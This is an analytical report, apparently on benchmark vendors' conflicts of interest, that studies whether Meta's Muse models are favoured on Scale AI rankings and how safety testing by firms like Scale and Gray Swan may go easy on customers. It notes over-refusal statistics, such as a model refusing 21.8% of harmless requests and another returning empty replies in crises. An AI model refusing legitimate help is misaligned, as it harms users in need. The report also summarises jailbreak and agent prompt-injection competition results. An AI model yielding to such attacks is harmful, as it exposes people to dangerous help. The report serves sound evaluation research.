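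Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. The report still states METR's main conclusions about risk, which Anthropic let METR share freely. The developer therefore had considerable power over what the public could check, even without a fee.

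METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot examine the withheld evidence, but they know that it exists and which conclusions depend on it.

If a model is missing from a vendor's ranking, readers may not be able to tell whether the firm never tested it or withheld a poor score at the developer's request. Mercor did disclose that it had removed or withheld scores when it found models giving several answers at once. There is no public evidence that Scale, Mercor or Surge has hidden a result to please a customer, but an outsider would need a full list of the models each firm had tested to rule it out.

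## How to measure whether a grader favours its customers

Leaked questions, practice on similar tasks, shared taste and commercial pressure would all make a customer's model score higher on the vendor's benchmark than expected from its results elsewhere. The vendor effect is the extra score a model gets because its developer has a commercial tie to the vendor, whatever the mechanism. Outsiders can try to estimate it from published scores, without access to training data.

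### An estimating model

The simplest approach treats a score as a sum:

S = a + d + vT + e

| Term | Meaning | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| S | A model's score on one benchmark | Published rankings |
| a | The model's ability, assumed to be the same on every benchmark | Its scores on several tests by firms with no tie to its developer |
| d | How easy the benchmark is (lower for a harder one) | Scores from several models with no tie to the benchmark's owner |
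| T | 1 if the developer has a tie to the benchmark's owner, 0 if not | Customer lists and the dates of contracts |
| v | The vendor effect | Estimated from the other terms |
| e | Noise | Repeated runs and the number of tasks |

Take two models with invented scores. Model M's developer buys data from the vendor and model N's developer does not. M scores 60 on the vendor's test and 50 on an outside test, while N scores 55 on both. Comparing the models on the same test cancels its difficulty, and comparing the two tests cancels the models' abilities:

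v = (60 − 55) − (50 − 55) = 10 points

The vendor effect would include any favouritism by the vendor and any advantage M gained from training on similar tasks or learning the taste of the vendor's experts. But M may simply be better at the subject of the vendor's test, and the formula would then wrongly count that strength as part of the vendor effect. The outside test should therefore cover the same skill as closely as possible.

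The estimate is also noisy because it combines four uncertain scores. If their errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 2²) = 4 points, and the 95% interval around an estimate of 10 points runs from about 2 to 18.

The formula also requires that N's developer has no tie to the vendor. If the vendor gave both models the same advantage, it would cancel out and the estimate would be zero. This seriously limits the formula's use for Scale, Mercor and Surge, because most leading developers have bought from at least one of them. An outsider can often estimate only whether one customer gains more than the others.

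Simple subtraction works badly near the top of a scale, where a model has little room to improve. A common remedy is the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab has fitted to 81 AI models' answers to a 400-item safety test. With a vendor effect added, it becomes

p = σ(θ − z + vT), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task, θ is the model's ability, z is the task's difficulty, and the e in σ(x) is the constant 2.718. On this scale, moving from 94% to 99% is about nine times as large a change as moving from 50% to 55%. Epoch AI uses similar curves in its Capabilities Index to combine many benchmarks into one measure of ability and to estimate the score a model of that ability should get on each. An analyst could compare a model's actual score on a vendor's test with this expected score, provided the ability estimate excluded the vendor's own tests.

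### Meta's Muse models on Scale's rankings

Scale AI is a natural case because Meta owns nearly half of it. On 22 October 2026, the main rankings page of Scale Labs showed the top three models on 19 rankings. Models from Muse, the family Meta has released since April 2026, came first on at least five of them. The table adds three rankings on which the main page did not show Muse in the top three. PRBench is Scale's test of professional reasoning, and HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks for missing information.

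| Ranking | Places held by Muse models | How Scale marks it | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Three judge models with rubrics | 359 of 718 |
| PRBench Finance | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | OpenAI's o4-mini with rubrics | All 600 |
| PRBench Legal | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | OpenAI's o4-mini with rubrics | All 500 |
| HiL-Bench | 1st, 2nd | A correct solution in at least one of three runs | 200 of 300 |
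| MCP Atlas | 1st | Gemini 2.5 Pro checks facts in the answer | 500 of 1,000 |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | 9th | Claude Opus 4.5 with rubrics | All 124 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, older version | 1st, 3rd | Automatic tests | All 731 ranked tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | None in the top three | Human experts | 10 of 240 |

Muse Spark 1.1 leads the older version of Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* with 61.5%, and automatic tests do the marking. This contradicts the apparent pattern that Muse does well where a model marks the answers and badly where code or people do. The main page shows only the newer version, on which the top three models all score above 99%, so even a large vendor effect would barely show there.

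A model's absence from a ranking also does not mean it scored badly. In July, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed 15 systems, none of them a Muse model. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* ranking for refactoring (restructuring code) listed no Muse model in June. Muse Spark 1.1 did score low on the SWE Atlas questions about code, with 42.2% against the leader's 63.2%. Scale Labs ran it in a general-purpose agent program, while the top four models ran in their developers' own programs. GPT-5.4 gained only 4.5 points from using OpenAI's program, so the difference in software probably explains a small part of Muse's deficit.

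Some of the missing models were Muse's competitors. In late October, the MCP Atlas ranking of how well models use software tools included no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, although Scale had already ranked both families on other tests. Muse Spark 1.1 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 88.1% to 87.2%, but the two were effectively tied because Scale Labs gives each score a margin of error of about two points.

Muse's dominance had weakened by early December, after Scale tested more models. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had 41 entries by then, and Claude Fable 5.2 was within 2.3 points of Muse Wonder 1.0. Both scores had margins of error of more than four points. On PRBench Legal, Scale Labs listed more than 60 models, and Claude Fable 5.1 was third.

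Scale's pages for HiL-Bench, MCP Atlas, PRBench Legal, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE Atlas do not mention Meta's stake, and neither do the limitations and ethics statements in the DistressBench paper. A reader who sees three Muse models at the top of a ranking therefore does not learn there that Meta has a stake in the grader.

### The same models on outside tests

On broad outside measures, Muse models are strong but do not lead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports that the model scored 54 on the index, compared with 55 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for Claude Opus 5. It came first on DistressBench. A general index is a weak measure of crisis support, so the difference between the model's two rankings is not an estimate of the vendor effect.

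WildClawBench, the Chinese research group InternLM's 60-task test of AI agents, is a closer counterpart to MCP Atlas. Seven of the leading models on WildClawBench also appear on MCP Atlas.

| Model | MCP Atlas | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3 | 62.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.3 | 54.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 62.2 |
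| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 58.2 |
| Average of the six rivals | 80.7 | 61.5 |

The formula gives (88.1 − 80.7) − (54.8 − 61.5), or about 14 points in Muse's favour. The result varies with the choice of rival, from 5.5 points against Kimi K3 to 18.7 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A placebo test shows that the 14 points are weak evidence of favouritism. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, has no known ownership tie to Scale. But if we treat Kimi K3 as the tied model and compare it with the five Anthropic and OpenAI models, the formula gives it a "vendor effect" of about 10 points. Differences between the two tests can evidently produce a large figure without any such tie. WildClawBench is also an imperfect match for MCP Atlas because it is small and mixes text with images and video.

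There is outside evidence that Muse models are good at using tools. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 also topped JobBench, another test of tool use. Meta's model card for the smaller Muse Glimmer, reproduced by the cloud computing company Qubrid, gives it 75.5% on the public half of MCP Atlas, against 62.5% for its nearest rival. Muse Glimmer also led on τ³-Banking, which is not a Scale test, by 23.5% to 16.7%, but its lead over the same rival on WildClawBench was only 4.4 points. Meta chose which of these results to publish, so Scale's decisions about its own rankings cannot explain the pattern.

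HiL-Bench rewards a model for detecting when it lacks information. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 improved from 4 to 18 on a separate knowledge test, mainly by declining to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong. The two skills are related, so this improvement makes it more plausible that Muse models are really strong on HiL-Bench, though the ones that lead it are later than Muse Spark 1.1.

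The outside evidence on professional work is less favourable to Muse Spark. On PRBench Legal, the original Muse Spark scored 52.3%, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight percentage points above GPT-5.4. On GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks scored with Elo ratings, FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* reports scores of 1,427 for Muse Spark, 1,607 for Opus 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4. At those ratings, Muse Spark's work would beat GPT-5.4's about 19% of the time. FlowVideo is a secondary source, and the GDPval-AA tasks require finished files, while the PRBench tasks require written advice.

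PRBench also has odd results unrelated to Meta. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1% on the legal test, below the much older GPT-5 at 49.0%, even though the judge is an OpenAI model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost 10 points below Fable 5.1, which ran at a higher effort setting. The rubrics may reward an answer style that some newer models no longer use, and Muse models may happen to write in that style.

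Even on identical tasks, the comparison depends on who runs the test. Scale measured the original Muse Spark at 55.0% on the older SWE-Bench Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.1%. The aggregator AI Stats lists the developers' own figures as 52.4% and 54.2%. Muse was therefore 8.9 points ahead in Scale's runs and 1.8 behind in the developers' runs, a difference of 10.7. Training on similar tasks cannot explain this, because it would raise Muse's score in both sets of runs. Nor can a grader's taste, because the tests are scored automatically. Google may have used agent software that suited Gemini better. The same problem may affect Scale's MCP Atlas ranking, which includes figures identical to several that CodingFleet's blog page *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* credits to developers' own tests.

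### Looking for a leak or a biased judge

Scale's data allow a rough check for leaked MCP Atlas tasks. Scale published the scores of 20 models on all 1,000 tasks and on the 500 public ones, so a model's score on the private half is twice its overall score minus its public score. The original Muse Spark scored 82.4% on the public half and 82.0% on the private half. The other 19 models scored an average of 5.9 points higher on the public half than on the private half, and GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points higher.

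Muse Spark therefore got no unusual benefit from the public tasks. Its unusually good result on the private ones is what a leak from Scale to Meta would produce, but it isn't good evidence of one. Kimi K2.5's result was more unusual, since it did slightly better on the private half than on the public half. The gaps between the two halves for the other 19 models have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and Muse Spark's gap is about two standard deviations from their average, which is unremarkable for one model out of 20.

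*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on clinician-written conversations about suicide and self-harm, offers a better check on the judges. One of its three judge models was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which came last when tested, with 41.2%. The researchers then marked one of the three runs again with judges from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The new judges were stricter, but the top five models stayed in the same order, with Meta's three Muse models first. A pro-Meta bias in Llama's marking therefore cannot explain their lead.

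Both sets of judges used the same rubrics, so the check can't detect a preference built into the rubrics themselves. A preference for longer replies is one possible example. The leading model's typical reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies tended to score higher. Adjusting for length moved the leader from first to seventh. The researchers cautioned that this adjustment may be too harsh, because a reply that names a crisis line and sets out a safety plan has to be longer.

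Meta's models could also have learned what these tests reward by training on similar tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) showed that training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results, and that the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. Meta buys training data from Scale, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page says the model's training material included third-party data but does not name the datasets. No public source shows that Meta trained a Muse model on tasks resembling Scale's benchmarks, and any developer could have trained models on the public tasks.

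### Before and after June 2025

If Meta's purchase of its stake in Scale in June 2025 created a vendor effect, Meta's models should have risen more on Scale's rankings afterwards than they did elsewhere. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models led Scale's first rankings in 2024. By October 2026, Meta's Muse led several of Scale's rankings.

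Meta's models changed completely in between. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta put Wang, Scale's former chief executive, in charge of a new laboratory, hired researchers from competitors and rebuilt its training methods. A proper comparison would subtract Meta's improvement on outside tests from its improvement on Scale's. That would remove the effect of general progress, but not the effect of a new emphasis on the subjects Scale tests, which Wang might have brought from Scale without bringing any test material.

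Scale's treatment of Llama 4 Maverick is more informative, because Meta released that model two months before the deal. When Scale launched PRBench after the deal, OpenAI models took the top places. Llama 4 Maverick is last on PRBench Legal and second from last on the older SWE-Bench Pro. These rankings are evidence that Meta's part-ownership did not lead Scale to inflate a weak Meta model's scores, but they cannot rule out an effect of training data that Meta bought later.

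### Tests that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for Muse's lead predicts a different set of results from three further tests, as long as only one explanation is at work.

| Explanation | New test of the same skill, by another author and in another format | Blind re-marking by outsiders, without the vendor's rubric | Independent rerun of the vendor's test with equal settings |
|---|---|---|---|
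| Real strength | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead remains |
| Practice with the test's format | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead remains |
| Shared taste | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |
| Favourable settings or missing rivals | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead shrinks |

The new test has to use a different format because a close copy would preserve any benefit from practice. The rerun has to include every current rival, and it should keep the vendor's rubric so that only the running conditions change. Leaked questions and practice would produce similar results in this table, so distinguishing them would require a fourth test with new questions in the old format.

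Some of this work could start now. Rein and colleagues are releasing all 25 models' answers to the public half of DistressBench, and outside clinicians could mark them with the models' names removed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) also describes a new test of crisis support by the company Mpathic, with 300 role-played conversations designed by 50 clinicians. Mpathic published its results in May, before Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, so somebody would need to run the newer models on the test.

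Independent reruns are practical too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing every model on Scale's public coding tasks with the same set-up. The Center developed the Remote Labor Index jointly with Scale, so it is not fully independent, but it can still check whether Scale's running conditions favour anyone.

Even if these tests suggested that Meta's model had practised on similar tasks, they could not show where those tasks came from. It would be a vendor effect only if Meta had bought them from Scale, but Meta could also have bought them from a competitor or written its own.

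## What changes when the score is about safety

A vendor could distort a safety score in the same ways as a coding score, through leaked questions, familiar formats, shared taste or commercial pressure. The stakes differ because a safety result can support a decision to release a model. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", a document published with a release.

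Safety scores are also harder to interpret. A coding score counts the tasks a model completed, and anyone with the code can check them. Many safety scores depend on what testers failed to make a model do, so a good result may mean that the model is safe or that the testers missed something. Training adds to the uncertainty, because a model trained on one firm's dangerous requests may learn to refuse requests written in that firm's style but still help when they are worded differently.

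### FORTRESS

FORTRESS is Scale's test of whether models will help with weapons, political violence or organised crime. A small group of Scale's red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts in March and April 2025 (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, *FORTRESS*, 2025). The public set has 500 requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. A prompt refined against one company's model tends to be unfairly hard on that company, so the red teamers divided their trial runs almost equally between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and everyone else. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked the specialist knowledge of real criminals and terrorists.

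For each request, the red teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives specific, usable help. Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer every question, and the majority decides. The average risk score on the public set is

R = (100/500) × Σ (yᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the number of questions about request i and yᵢ is the number that received a majority "yes". Lower is better. The judges agreed with human markers about 89% of the time, but this is probably a little flattering, because Scale had already discarded the 60 rubrics on which they agreed least.

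An average score can hide a rare but serious failure. One completely dangerous answer among 500 adds only 0.2 points to the score, but an attacker may need only one. An attacker can also choose among models. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of 26 models gave to each request, the risk score was 89.0, compared with 78.05 for the worst single model, DeepSeek R1.

A model could get a perfect risk score by refusing everything, so every dangerous request has a harmless counterpart. In a pair about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, the dangerous request asks for a modernised plan that would succeed, and the harmless one asks what happened. Another judge model counts how many harmless requests each model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 3.8% but had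 a higher risk score of 40.28.

Scale AI publishes both numbers on its *Fortress* page but ranks models by risk alone, so a model that refused every request would come first. Meta owns part of Scale, but its models are not at the top of this ranking. Its Muse Spark model is tied for 22nd.

Before publication, Knight and colleagues gave their findings and datasets to the companies whose models they had tested. This lets developers fix weaknesses, but it also gives them material to train on. Sharing the data is also hard to reconcile with Scale's first-exposure rule, because the FORTRESS ranking includes Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from a developer that had already received the data.

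### DistressBench

DistressBench measures how well a model supports someone in a suicide or self-harm crisis, when refusing to talk can do harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. A Google model drafted each rubric from the clinician's notes, and the clinician revised it. Rein and colleagues report that clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more.

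Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. Three judge models vote on whether the final reply meets it, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had three criteria weighted 18, 12 and 10, a reply that missed only the last would score 30 out of 40, or 75%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the best, a Meta model, scored 88.4%.

There is no separate score for excessive refusal, but a refusal loses marks for whatever help it leaves out, and an empty reply scores zero. This scoring exposed Claude Fable 5's empty replies, which a test of refusals would have missed. The model returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts overall. The rate was 34.2% for conversations about escalating distress but under 1% for those about planning a suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter responsible belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access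 the model.

Missing replies also distorted a comparison between versions. Fable 5.1 scored 2.1 points higher than Fable 5, but only because it replied more often. On the conversations both versions answered, it scored 2.3 points lower.

Models were better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards outside help 35.3% of the time. Most of these replies were incomplete rather than useless, since 94.5% of the conversations in a sample of 200 offered some route to human help. It is also uncertain how closely the overall score tracks good care, because clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send.

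Rein and colleagues say that DistressBench is not licensed as training data. They recruited clinicians through a data-collection platform but do not say whether the clinicians also write training data for developers. Neither benchmark's ethics statement says which of the tested developers are Scale's customers.

### Other firms that sell both safety training and safety tests

Gray Swan both supplies training data and tests models, according to its own catalogue. It sells pre-release tests, and for developers who publish their models' weights it also sells safety training that changes those weights. It also offers specialist datasets and a "continuous stream of adversarial findings" for use in post-training. Another product, Cygnal, blocks attacks on AI systems already in use, and Gray Swan says it trained Cygnal on attacks that work against the latest models.

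Mpathic, which published the crisis-support test mentioned earlier, may have a similar double role, but the evidence is less specific. GeekWire reports that the company works with leading developers to prevent harmful behaviour, which does not establish that it sells training data. Trained clinicians, not judge models, score the answers on its test.

Developers sometimes help correct the tests their models take. According to *Gray Swan*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic and Gray Swan found and fixed grading errors in a Gray Swan benchmark on which Mythos Preview had the best result. The corrections may well have been right, since a developer has good reason to examine its own model's failures closely. But it has less reason to look for successful attacks that the grader missed. Publishing every model's score before and after the corrections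 would show whether they favoured any developer.

### Government use of Scale and Gray Swan

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Under the agreement, Scale and the institute would develop tests together and Scale would run them. Testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale said developers could also use the results to improve their models before release. It gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as examples of test subjects, so the agreement does not show that the government relied on Scale to test for dangerous abilities.

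The agreement's status is unclear. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with developers that let the government test models itself before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements could exist alongside Scale's or have made it unnecessary. Scale has continued to seek this kind of work. In October 2025, it announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025). In an undated proposal for national security testing, Scale AI argues that outside evaluators should build the tests, run them and report to the government.

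People also move between the two sides. Christina Knight, who led the FORTRESS project, had been a senior policy adviser at the US institute, according to *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Her experience there is useful for designing a test and is not evidence of favouritism.

Gray Swan's work with governments is better documented. In March and April 2025, it and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. The organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest, and the US institute joined as a co-judge. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic as sponsors. Their money went towards prizes for the attackers, so it funded more searching for weaknesses.

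### The incentive to look less hard

A firm that wants to please a developer can search less thoroughly for flaws instead of hiding the ones it finds. It can stop after two weeks instead of four, use less experienced testers, or repeat familiar attacks instead of inventing new ones, and still write a report in which every sentence is accurate.

Suppose a model has three serious flaws, and a test has a 0.5 probability of finding each one. If finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding the others, the test will miss all three with probability 0.5³, or one time in eight. The table shows this probability for better and worse tests. The last column assumes that half of all models have three flaws and the other half have none.

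| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of missing all three | Chance that a model with a clean report has three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 0.25 | 42.2% | 29.7% |

A report of "no successful attacks" means little unless the firm also describes how hard it looked, including how many attempts it made, because a weak test can produce the same result as a thorough one. In the 2025 competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would find nothing about 70% of the time, and 100 attempts would find nothing about 3% of the time. The actual chances will differ because real attempts are not independent and some models are much harder to break.

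Independence is especially doubtful when a firm tests a model it helped to train. If its red teamers supplied the attacks used in the safety training, the model has learned to resist the attacks they know, and the remaining flaws are mostly ones they did not think of. They will probably miss those flaws again when they test the model. Suppose the model has three flaws and the team has an even chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the team has a one in eight chance of missing all three. In the extreme case, where it finds either all three or none, that chance rises to one in two.

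As with other benchmarks, a firm has reasons to search thoroughly for weaknesses, because it can profit from exposing them and needs to protect its reputation. But once it has sold a remedy, a retest that finds many flaws makes its own product look bad. There is no public evidence that Scale or Gray Swan has searched less thoroughly to please a customer.

Users can discover an inflated coding score within days if the model they bought cannot fix their software. A danger missed in safety testing may stay hidden until somebody tries to exploit it, and that person will probably not report it. Other researchers can confirm a reported flaw by repeating the attack, but this does not help them find flaws the testers missed.

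### Whether safety gains carry over to new prompts

Axios' *Study* (2026), an August article on how chatbots handle suicide risk, reports that they have improved on older systems, which more often produced harmful content with no safety response. It adds that giving a hotline number or expressing concern does not solve the problem by itself.

Good behaviour on familiar prompts often doesn't carry over to new ones. Stanford AIMS Lab classes one version of HarmBench, a well-known safety test, as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. That version makes each harmful request directly, while the original disguises the requests using 16 attack methods. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 study that tested ten commercial models using some FORTRESS prompts, found that direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time and one kind of disguised request succeeded 86.0%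 of the time.

A later Gray Swan competition tested 13 leading models with attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts and at least one success against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, goes further and says that such tests create a false sense of security. Zou was presenting results from competitions run by Gray Swan, which sells the alternative to fixed tests.

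Longer conversations cause similar failures. Rein and colleagues had red teamers hold 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, with a Google model that passes ordinary short refusal tests. Eighteen of the conversations had at least one violation, most often because the model kept agreeing with a person in crisis. The red teamers were trying to cause failures and used only one model, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would see these failures.

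These studies changed the wording, the attack or the length of the conversation, but none tested whether a vendor's safety data had taught a model to pass that vendor's own test. FORTRESS could provide some evidence, because about half of its roughly 1,010 prompts are private. All 26 models in the original paper had slightly lower risk scores on the full set than on the public half (12.96 and 14.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example). The private prompts therefore seem to have been a little easier to handle safely, even before any of these models could have trained on the public ones.

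A newer model that did much better on the public half than on the other half would probably have learned the published prompts. Scale Labs listed a best risk score of 5.78 in October 2026, but the ranking gives only one combined figure for each model. An outsider could separate the two halves by running the public prompts with the same judges, as with MCP Atlas. Comparing the halves would not detect training on new prompts by the same red teamers, which could lower the risk score on both. To measure that effect, a vendor would have to train a model on its safety data and then let an unrelated team attack it, as Mercor did when it tested its office-trained models on other firms' benchmarks. Neither Scale nor Gray Swan appears to have published such an experiment.

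## What clinical trials show about sponsor bias

Drug makers have paid for tests of their own products for decades, so medicine has far more evidence than AI on how commercial ties affect results. Studies paid for by a product's maker tend to favour that product, which is called sponsor bias. Researchers have measured it by comparing thousands of company-funded trials with others, and much of it seems to arise without anyone inventing data.

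### How a drug trial works and who runs it

A drug that looks promising in animals goes through three phases of human trials, each with more participants, before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Companies often run further trials, known as Phase IV, after approval to check safety, set the drug apart from its competitors and give sales staff results to cite.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to groups called arms. One arm takes the new drug, while another takes a placebo or an established drug. If the trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking what. The researchers then compare the arms on an outcome, which for antidepressants is usually the share of patients whose depression score has fallen by at least half after about eight weeks.

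The company that pays for a clinical trial is its sponsor. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, reports that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds 70% of trials. Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run all or part of the trial. A CRO may help design the study, recruit patients, collect and analyse the data, or draft the paper.

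Drug makers turned to contract research organizations (CROs) mainly to save time and money, since a CRO can recruit patients quickly and in cheaper countries. *Truly independent research?*, a BMJ investigation (Lenzer, 2008), reports that a former head of GlaxoSmithKline said a trial cost about $3,000 per participant in Romania and $30,000 in the United States. Only a handful of CROs existed in 1980. By 2003, they were involved in 64% of trials in the first three phases. The ten largest had revenue of about $34 billion in 2022, according to *Outsourcing Model Usage and its Relationship to Clinical Trial Performance* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023).

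A sponsor that hires a contract research organisation (CRO) usually keeps control of the trial. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* looked at who handled the data in 69 industry trials published in The Lancet. The sponsor alone analysed the data in 42% of them, a CRO alone in 7%, and the academic authors alone in 3%. In the rest, several parties shared the analysis or the documents were unclear.

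### The Cochrane review

In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al.). The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials (Sismondo, 2021, *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*).

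Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to have them. The gap was slightly larger for overall conclusions, which were 1.34 times as likely to be favourable in sponsored studies. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the bias came from how authors described their findings. The review could not determine whether sponsored studies played down side effects, because only four papers had usable figures and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

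Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the sponsored studies were less rigorous. They found no difference in how researchers had randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. A reader who relied on the standard checklist would have rated them at least as highly as the independent ones and missed the bias.

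The checklist misses sponsor bias because it covers how carefully researchers carried out a study. It does not cover whether they gave the competing drug at a sensible dose, or whether the sponsor has another, unpublished trial of the same drug. A benchmark can likewise have careful experts, a tested judge model and narrow margins of error, and still favour some developers through its choice of tasks.

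The review has an important weakness as evidence that sponsorship causes favorable results, because it compares trials of different drugs and companies may fund the drugs most likely to work. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if every trial were run fairly. This explanation is harder to apply to trials that compare two companies' drugs directly. UCSF's *Industry funding changes study results research shows* (2012) reports Lundh's comment on an earlier version of the review that the sponsor's own drug most often came out ahead in such trials.

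### Rival antipsychotics that each beat the other

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) studied direct comparisons between newer schizophrenia drugs. Of the 42 reports they found, 33 had company funding. They took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then rated which drug the abstract favoured.

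The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30. The two doctors never disagreed about which drug had come out ahead. If the sponsor's drug had only an even chance of winning each time, the probability of 27 or more wins would be

P = [C(30,27) + C(30,28) + C(30,29) + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about one in 240,000. Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 30. The result was almost the same among the 21 abstracts that had gone through peer review, with 19 wins for the sponsor.

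Which of two drugs came out ahead could depend on which company had paid for the trial. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply back better drugs, because two competing drugs cannot both be better overall. However, one may control symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain, and each company can choose the comparison that favours its own drug. The doctors also rated only the abstracts, whose conclusions may be more favourable than the trial data.

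### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom used 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to measure how a drug's results against the same competitor or placebo differed with and without its maker's involvement. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

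The placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, show how the calculation works. The table gives the share of patients who responded to treatment.

| Trials | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is 16 minus 2, or 14 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo group's response matters because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials. Those trials may have recruited people who were more likely to recover anyway.

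To combine all the drugs, Oostrom fitted the equation

y = α + βS + γX + G + ε

where y is how much better an arm did than the placebo, or than the least effective arm if there was no placebo. S is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and X covers the year of publication and the rating scale. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pair of drugs, α is an overall constant and ε is noise. Because of G, the estimate of β comes only from trials that tested the same drug against the same alternative.

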